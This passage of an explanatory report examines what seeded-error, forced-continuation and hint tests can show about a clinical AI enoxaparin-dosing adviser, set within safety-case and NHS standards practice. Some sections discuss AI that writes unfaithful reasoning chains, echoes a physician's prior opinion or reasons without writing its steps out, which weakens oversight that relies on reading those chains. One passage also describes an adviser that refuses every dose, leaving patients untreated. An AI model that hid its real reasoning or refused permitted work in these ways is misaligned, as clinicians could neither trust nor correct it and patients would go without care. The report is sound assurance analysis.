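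There is more direct evidence for warnings from other models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic-light rating averaged across three language models from different families.

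The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the traffic light. The traffic light probably mattered more, because only it could indicate which advice was wrong. Its value would depend on how well the three models caught errors, and if they all missed one, a green light could make the physician less careful. The trial also included errors in half the cases. If errors were rarer in practice, a larger share of the warnings could be false alarms.

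Asking for the clinician's view before showing the AI's may protect independent judgement, but the evidence is still weak. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode (2026) recommends that clinicians form an assessment first and that developers build this step into their software. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

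Another trial, by Everett and colleagues, tested with 70 US-licensed physicians whether it matters if the AI or the physician gives an opinion first. The physicians' reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not significant. The order did seem to affect the AI. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, its answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had already seen them, and in 3% when it went first.

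An AI that has seen the doctor's opinion may therefore repeat it, and the doctor may mistake the agreement for independent support. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask vendors for a demonstration in which the doctor and the AI each record an opinion before seeing the other's, and then watch how the doctor handles a disagreement.

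## Which assurance claims the test results can support

Suppose a developer offers a hospital an AI adviser for enoxaparin doses, along with results from seeded-error tests, forced continuations and hint tests. The hospital must decide what it can conclude from these results. An assurance claim states a property of a system and its conditions of use, so that evidence can count for or against the claim. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

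### Claims, arguments and evidence

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and many other safety-critical industries have since adopted them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts that a safety case commonly has. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects those facts to the claim.

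| Part | Invented example for the enoxaparin adviser |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the adviser misreads the creatinine, the wrong dose does not reach the patient |
| Evidence | In 500 test cases with a misread creatinine, a separate program detected every mismatch with the record and blocked the order |
| Argument | The program reads the record directly, so the model's misreading cannot affect it, and nobody can place an order without it |

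Writing out the argument makes its gaps easier to find. In this example, if the record contains an out-of-date creatinine value, the program and the model will both use it.

It is easy to leave out the argument that links evidence to an assurance claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between. A benchmark score for a step verifier can leave the same gap. The score supports a claim about patients only if someone can argue that real errors resemble those seeded in the benchmark and that clinicians act on the verifier's alarms.

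Lee and colleagues distinguish several kinds of claim. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, while a marginal claim is that it is at least as safe as an alternative, such as its previous version. A constrained claim applies only within stated limits. Tests of reasoning cover particular faults, cases and model versions, so they nearly always support constrained claims.

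Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that marginal claims often relied on a baseline whose own safety was unclear. Many studies did not state whether their evidence was independent, recent or reproducible. At most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), at the University of York, take a whole-system approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. The argument is balanced because it covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, integrated because it combines technical and social evidence, and grounded because it builds on established safety practice. For the enoxaparin adviser, the system would include the patient's record, the screen that shows the advice, the pharmacist who checks the order, and the ward's procedure for when the software is down.

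### NHS safety standards

England's National Health Service (NHS) applies these ideas in two standards. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other organizations that use it. Manufacturers must manage clinical risks throughout development, appoint a clinical safety officer, and keep safety documents, including a clinical safety case and a hazard log that lists what could go wrong and how to control it.

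A hospital has the right to see the manufacturer's safety case report, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, so it could ask how the manufacturer tested the enoxaparin adviser's reasoning. But the manufacturer may have built the adviser on another company's model and have access only to a summary of that model's chain of thought.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address AI and similar technologies. Health bodies have a legal duty to "have regard to" the standards. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to require compliance, including from software suppliers. The consultation on new versions closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical risk management*, the official page for DCB0129.

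*Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a York thesis, presents a safety case for a similar product, a conversational agent that gives insulin advice for diabetes in pregnancy. The hazards in the safety case include giving an incorrect dose and failing to give any dose. Tests of reasoning can easily miss the second hazard. An enoxaparin adviser that questioned every creatinine value and never recommended a dose would have a propagation rate of zero but would leave patients with clots untreated.

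*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding evidence about a model's reasoning to existing clinical safety documents. For example, the hazard log could include analyses of which inputs influence the model most, and the safety case could include explanations of individual decisions. The proposal is conceptual and uses a simulated sepsis warning system as its worked example. For language models, it considers summaries of the chain of thought as one source of evidence. Using such a summary as evidence of how a model reached a dose would require a separate argument that the chain of thought is faithful and the summary accurate.

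### How other industries use planted faults

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. ISO 26262 is a related standard for road vehicles. *Using Fault Injection to Verify an AUTOSAR Application* explains that ISO 26262 uses fault injection to test whether safety mechanisms work and whether developers have implemented the safety requirements correctly. According to *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard*, fault injection is "highly recommended" at the system level for the two most demanding of the standard's four risk classes. One reason is that normal operation may never trigger some safety mechanisms.

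These tests usually start with a safety mechanism and a required response. An engineer might corrupt a sensor value and check that the vehicle reaches a safe state in time. Similarly, a tester could corrupt the model's creatinine value and check that the program that verifies enoxaparin doses blocks the order. Forced continuation, by contrast, usually tests whether the model happens to notice the error. Nobody designed a specific mechanism to catch the error or defined when the model must catch it.

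Engineers also measure how well a system detects its own dangerous failures:

$$\text{diagnostic coverage} = \frac{\text{rate of dangerous failures that the system detects}}{\text{rate of all dangerous failures}}$$

Whether a design complies with ISO 26262 often depends on this figure, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026). The figure gives more weight to failures that happen more often. A verifier's benchmark score instead depends on how often the benchmark's builders planted each type of error. Zheng and colleagues' verifier caught 97.5% of wrong quantities and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. If a model made these two errors equally often, the verifier would catch about 75% of them. If nine in ten were missing prerequisites, it would catch about 58%.

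Software testers plant bugs for similar reasons. In mutation testing, they make small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and count how many their tests detect. Error seeding uses planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 12 real ones, they might estimate that the program had 12/0.8 = 15 real bugs and that three remain. This estimate is reliable only if real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. That assumption is doubtful for language models, since those that Phan and colleagues tested recovered from many planted errors but few of their own.

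Some other assumptions carry over better to machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that machine learning has its own kinds of fault, such as errors in the training set, but that a failure is still usually an incorrect output for a given input. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that testers can use fault injection on machine learning if they adapt it to the type of model, for example by randomly changing a neural network's weights. It also notes that a trained model may still fail some of its tests, whereas developers of ordinary software can eliminate every error on known inputs.

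| Assumption in older practice | Does it hold for a language model? |
|---|---|
| Testers can recognize an incorrect output | Yes, if a reference such as the drug label defines the correct one |
| Developers can fix every known failure | Not reliably, because retraining can fix one case and spoil another |
| Engineers can list the components that may fail | Mostly only for the hardware and software around the model |
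| Testers can measure how much of the program they have exercised | Not in a way that shows how much of the model's behaviour they have covered |
| Planted errors are as easy to find as real ones | Doubtful |

IEC (2010) separates random hardware failures from systematic failures in part 7 of its standard. A worn component fails at an unpredictable time, while a software bug causes a failure whenever the same conditions return. Many of a language model's errors are probably closer to systematic failures, though they can look random because its answers vary between runs. If a model tends to confuse the two units for creatinine, it may fail repeatedly at a hospital that uses the less familiar one, and a low average failure rate could hide this problem.

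### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks five claims by how much they assert about the system.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it | Do current methods supply the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A checker finds a stated share of seeded errors | Chains with known errors of stated types, plus correct chains to measure false alarms | Wrong labels, or a lower detection rate on new chains with the same types of error | Yes |
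| 2. The model recovers from stated faults | Forced continuations on many separate cases, with uncorrupted chains for comparison; for an agent, also a record of whether contrary evidence arrived in time | Propagation above the stated limit, or an update to the model | Yes for some open models, but there is little medical evidence |
| 3. Answers depend on the written steps for a stated class of cases | Edits that each imply one correct new answer, with no conflicting information elsewhere in the prompt | Answers that stay the same or change in the wrong way | Partly, for tasks with a fixed rule |
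| 4. The chain omits no important influence | A way to find every important influence and check the chain for it | One important influence that the chain omits | No; hint tests cover only the cues that testers plant |
| 5. The system is safe for a stated use | A full safety case, with tests of the whole system, evidence from its users, patient outcomes and monitoring | An uncontrolled hazard, or more harm than the hospital has agreed to accept | Not from tests of reasoning alone |

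A stronger claim does not necessarily include the weaker ones. A dosing system could be safe even if the model's written steps had no effect on the dose, for example because a separate program calculated it. Claims 2 and 3 can also conflict, because a model that recovers from a planted error may not depend on its written steps.

The best evidence for claim 3 comes from tests like those of Somov and colleagues, but even in those tests the models often gave answers that did not follow from the edited steps. Xu and colleagues reported a chain-decoupling rate of 72.9%, which is a reason to doubt claim 3 for small models. A low rate would not establish the claim, because a chain can mention a new fact that has no effect on the answer.

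Test results can't support claim 4 because nobody can list everything that might influence a language model. A hint test could support a narrower claim, such as that the chain mentions a colleague's dose recommendation in at least 95% of cases where that recommendation changes the answer. FDA's guidance and the EU's AI Act both call for output that people can interpret, but neither requires evidence for claim 4.

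The three levels of rigour in IEC 61508 offer a rough way to judge the quality of evidence. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, quotes them. R1, the lowest, has few or no objective criteria for passing. R2 has objective criteria that can give high confidence, and R3 relies on systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof.

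By analogy, a panel's general opinion that a model reasons well would be R1 evidence. A forced-continuation test with a single correct dose, a stated pass mark and a measure of which cases it covers could approach R2. A proof that the ordering software blocks every twice-daily order when the recorded clearance is below 30 mL/min could reach R3, but only for that rule.

According to the 61508 Association's guide, an independent person is enough to review the least demanding safety functions, but the most demanding require an independent organization. A hospital could apply the same principle by asking for outside testing when a wrong dose could kill a patient.

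### What 300 tests without a failure show

If a tester plants 300 independent faults and the model follows none of them, the 95% upper bound on the propagation rate is about 1%. Safety engineers already use similar calculations. BSI's *BS IEC 61508-7:2000* (2000), the British edition of IEC 61508-7, includes statistical testing formulae for existing software.

The bound applies only to the kind of fault and patient in the test. If every fault was a false creatinine value, the result gives no assurance about a false dosing threshold or a missing allergy check. Testing ten kinds of fault 30 times each covers more faults but gives a much weaker bound of about 10% for each kind. The pooled bound of 1% would apply only if all ten kinds were equally common in practice.

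The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 300 faults come from 30 patients, with ten runs for each. If a model that resists the fault once for a patient always does so, the other nine runs add no information. There are then only 30 independent results, and the bound is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 10\%.$$

If the runs are only partly correlated, a common approximation for the effective number of tests is

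$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the total number of runs, $m$ is the number per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs for the same patient.

| Correlation between runs | Effective number of tests | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

A tester who sees no failures can't estimate the correlation between runs, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count patients instead of runs. Even 300 different patients may not be fully independent if their cases come from one template or one hospital.

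Small samples cannot support claims about very rare failures. An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate requires about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, so testers should decide on the number of tests in advance and report every result. If they stop early after a good run or discard a failure as an exception, the calculated bound is no longer valid.

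### Errors that pass two checks

A hospital may use both a step verifier and a clinician to catch errors. Lee and colleagues use the term "barrier argument" for the claim that several independent safeguards prevent harm. To estimate how many errors pass both, suppose that 5% of the adviser's cases contain a serious error, the verifier misses 10% of those, and the clinician misses 40% of what remains. Out of 1,000 cases:

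$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.40 = 2.$$

This estimate assumes that the errors the verifier misses are no harder for the clinician to catch than other errors. If the clinician misses everything the verifier misses, all five errors get through. This could happen if both rely on the same outdated creatinine result, or if the clinician checks less carefully because the verifier flagged nothing.

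Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In part 6 of its standard, IEC (2010) gives a method for estimating the effect of common causes on hardware. A simple version for the adviser would divide the verifier's misses into those with a shared cause, which the clinician also misses, and the rest:

| Share of the verifier's misses with a shared cause | Errors that get through, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
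| None | 2 |
| One quarter | 2.75 |
| All | 5 |

The result also depends heavily on the individual rates. The junior clinicians in the study that Ashoo summarizes caught only 15.8% of false statements. At that rate, about four errors in 1,000 would get through even if the misses were independent. Zheng and colleagues' verifier missed 46.6% of omitted prerequisites. If a verifier missed serious errors at that rate, and the clinician still missed 40%, about nine in 1,000 would get through.

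A hospital can measure how often clinicians catch errors that the verifier missed by giving them cases with such errors, mixed with correct cases. The clinicians should see the adviser's normal screen, including any message that the verifier found no problem. A separate test without the verifier, in which clinicians missed 40% of errors, would not be enough to establish this rate, because clinicians may read more or less carefully when a verifier is present.

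Two errors in 1,000 may still be too many, depending on how much harm they cause and how often clinicians would make serious dosing errors without the adviser. Before seeing the results, the hospital should decide what error rate it will accept.

### A defensible claim and an overreaching one

Suppose testers choose 300 different patients at random from the hospital's past cases, all with a clearance below 30 mL/min, and the adviser passes every test. The developer could defend this claim:

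Version 7 of the adviser still recommended once-daily enoxaparin for all 300 patients when testers replaced the creatinine value in its chain of reasoning with one that put the clearance above 30 mL/min but left the patients' records correct. The 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong twice-daily recommendations is 1% for this fault in similar patients. The result does not cover errors in the record or changes to the model, its instructions or its reasoning setting.

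This result would belong in the hazard log under incorrect dose. The claim doesn't cover how often the model misreads a creatinine value without interference. The developer can't estimate the number of wrong doses by multiplying that rate by 1%, because models may recover less often from their own errors than from errors introduced in a test.

A sales brochure might turn the same result into something much stronger:

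> The adviser shows how it reaches every dose, and tests prove that it is 99% safe for patients with kidney disease.

The first half of the claim assumes that the chain is faithful, which the test did not measure. If anything, the unchanged doses show that the model did not depend on the altered step. The second half treats recovery from one planted fault as proof that the whole system is safe. "Patients with kidney disease" could also include people on dialysis or people who need enoxaparin for other reasons, and the test included neither group.

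### Model updates and hidden reasoning

Test results can become outdated quickly. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications rely on another company's model, and the application's owner does not control when that company updates it. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier to name the model version, keep that version in service until tests of the new one are complete, and record the version with each recommendation.

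Changes to the adviser's instructions, its reasoning setting or the drug references it retrieves can also affect a result. Even a new program for summarizing the chain requires some retesting, because it may leave the dose unchanged but omit the misread creatinine that a clinician would have noticed.

Suppose the old version followed none of 300 independent faults and the new version follows three. If both versions were equally likely to fail, all three failures would occur in the new version's tests about one time in eight, so the difference is only weak evidence that the update made the adviser worse. However, the 95% upper bound on the new version's failure rate is about 2.6%, so the hospital can no longer claim a bound of 1%. The hospital should investigate each failure. It should also include new cases in every round of tests, because the developer may have used the old ones to improve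 the model.

An update can also improve the doses but weaken claims about the reasoning. *Safety Cases* (2024) rated 16 kinds of argument for the safety of advanced AI on practicality, strength and likely usefulness for very powerful systems. "Externalized reasoning", which relies on a model doing its important reasoning in text, was among the three best, although none received full marks. This argument is harder to use for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning.

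A hospital that moves to such a model needs new tests of causal dependence before it relies on claim 3. If the provider withholds the raw chain, the hospital has to rely on the developer's results or drop the claim. Claim 1 may still hold, because a verifier can find false steps even in a chain that has no effect on the answer. The hospital can keep any safeguard that does not rely on the chain, such as a program that calculates the clearance from the record.

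### Evidence from patients

No test of reasoning can replace evidence about patients' health. The hospital would want to know whether patients given enoxaparin have fewer serious bleeds and new clots when clinicians use the adviser. Even an adviser that always gives the right dose could do harm if it delays treatment or takes so long to check that clinicians neglect other patients.

Trials like that of Qazi and colleagues are closer to practice than benchmarks are. They can show that wrong advice lowers the quality of physicians' diagnoses, but because they use written cases, they can't show how many patients it harms.

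Outcome trials need many patients because serious harm may be rare. Suppose 1% of patients have a serious bleed under usual care. A trial would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 2% at the conventional 5% significance level. It would need more if patients treated by the same doctors tended to have similar outcomes. The model being tested could also change before the trial ended.

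Tests with simulated or past cases can help a hospital decide whether a trial is safe to start. After deployment, the hospital can monitor doses, bleeds, new clots and how often clinicians overrule the adviser. If clinicians overrule it less often, its advice may have improved, or they may have stopped checking it, so staff would still need to review a sample of cases.

### Whether a safety case needs tests of reasoning

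Some people would put most of the effort into testing the whole system's decisions. Feakins and colleagues describe Greenblatt's argument that safety cases for advanced AI can distort people's judgement and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A commenter on the forum post *Safety cases explained* compares the choice to boarding an aircraft. The commenter would trust repeated successful flights over abstract arguments, provided that the test flights resembled the real one, but would prefer to have both kinds of evidence.

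The practical case for this view is strong. The patient receives only the dose, and testing doses covers the effects of any reasoning the model leaves unwritten. These tests can expose bad reasoning, such as the false rule about patients over 75, if the test cases include an 80-year-old with normal kidney function. Testers also don't have to decide whether the chain of thought is faithful.

But the tester has to think to try that patient. Reading the reasoning chains could reveal the rule sooner and suggest which cases to test next, even if the chains are sometimes unfaithful. Decision tests also provide little evidence about rare situations that the sample doesn't contain. For example, a hundred successful flights would still leave a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the crash rate.

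Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to use because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, with flight tests as only one part of the evidence. They want AI safety cases to cover the whole life of a system in the same way. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms what its writers already believed. Adding a propagation rate to a safety case without explaining which hazard it concerns could have that effect.

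Whether the hospital needs to test the model's reasoning depends on what its safety case relies on. If it counts clinicians' review of the chain as a safeguard, it needs to show that the chain contains the information clinicians need and that they catch errors in it. If it instead uses a separate program to calculate the dose and shows clinicians the patient's creatinine, weight and clearance, it can leave out claims 3 and 4 and spend more time testing the program and the complete system.
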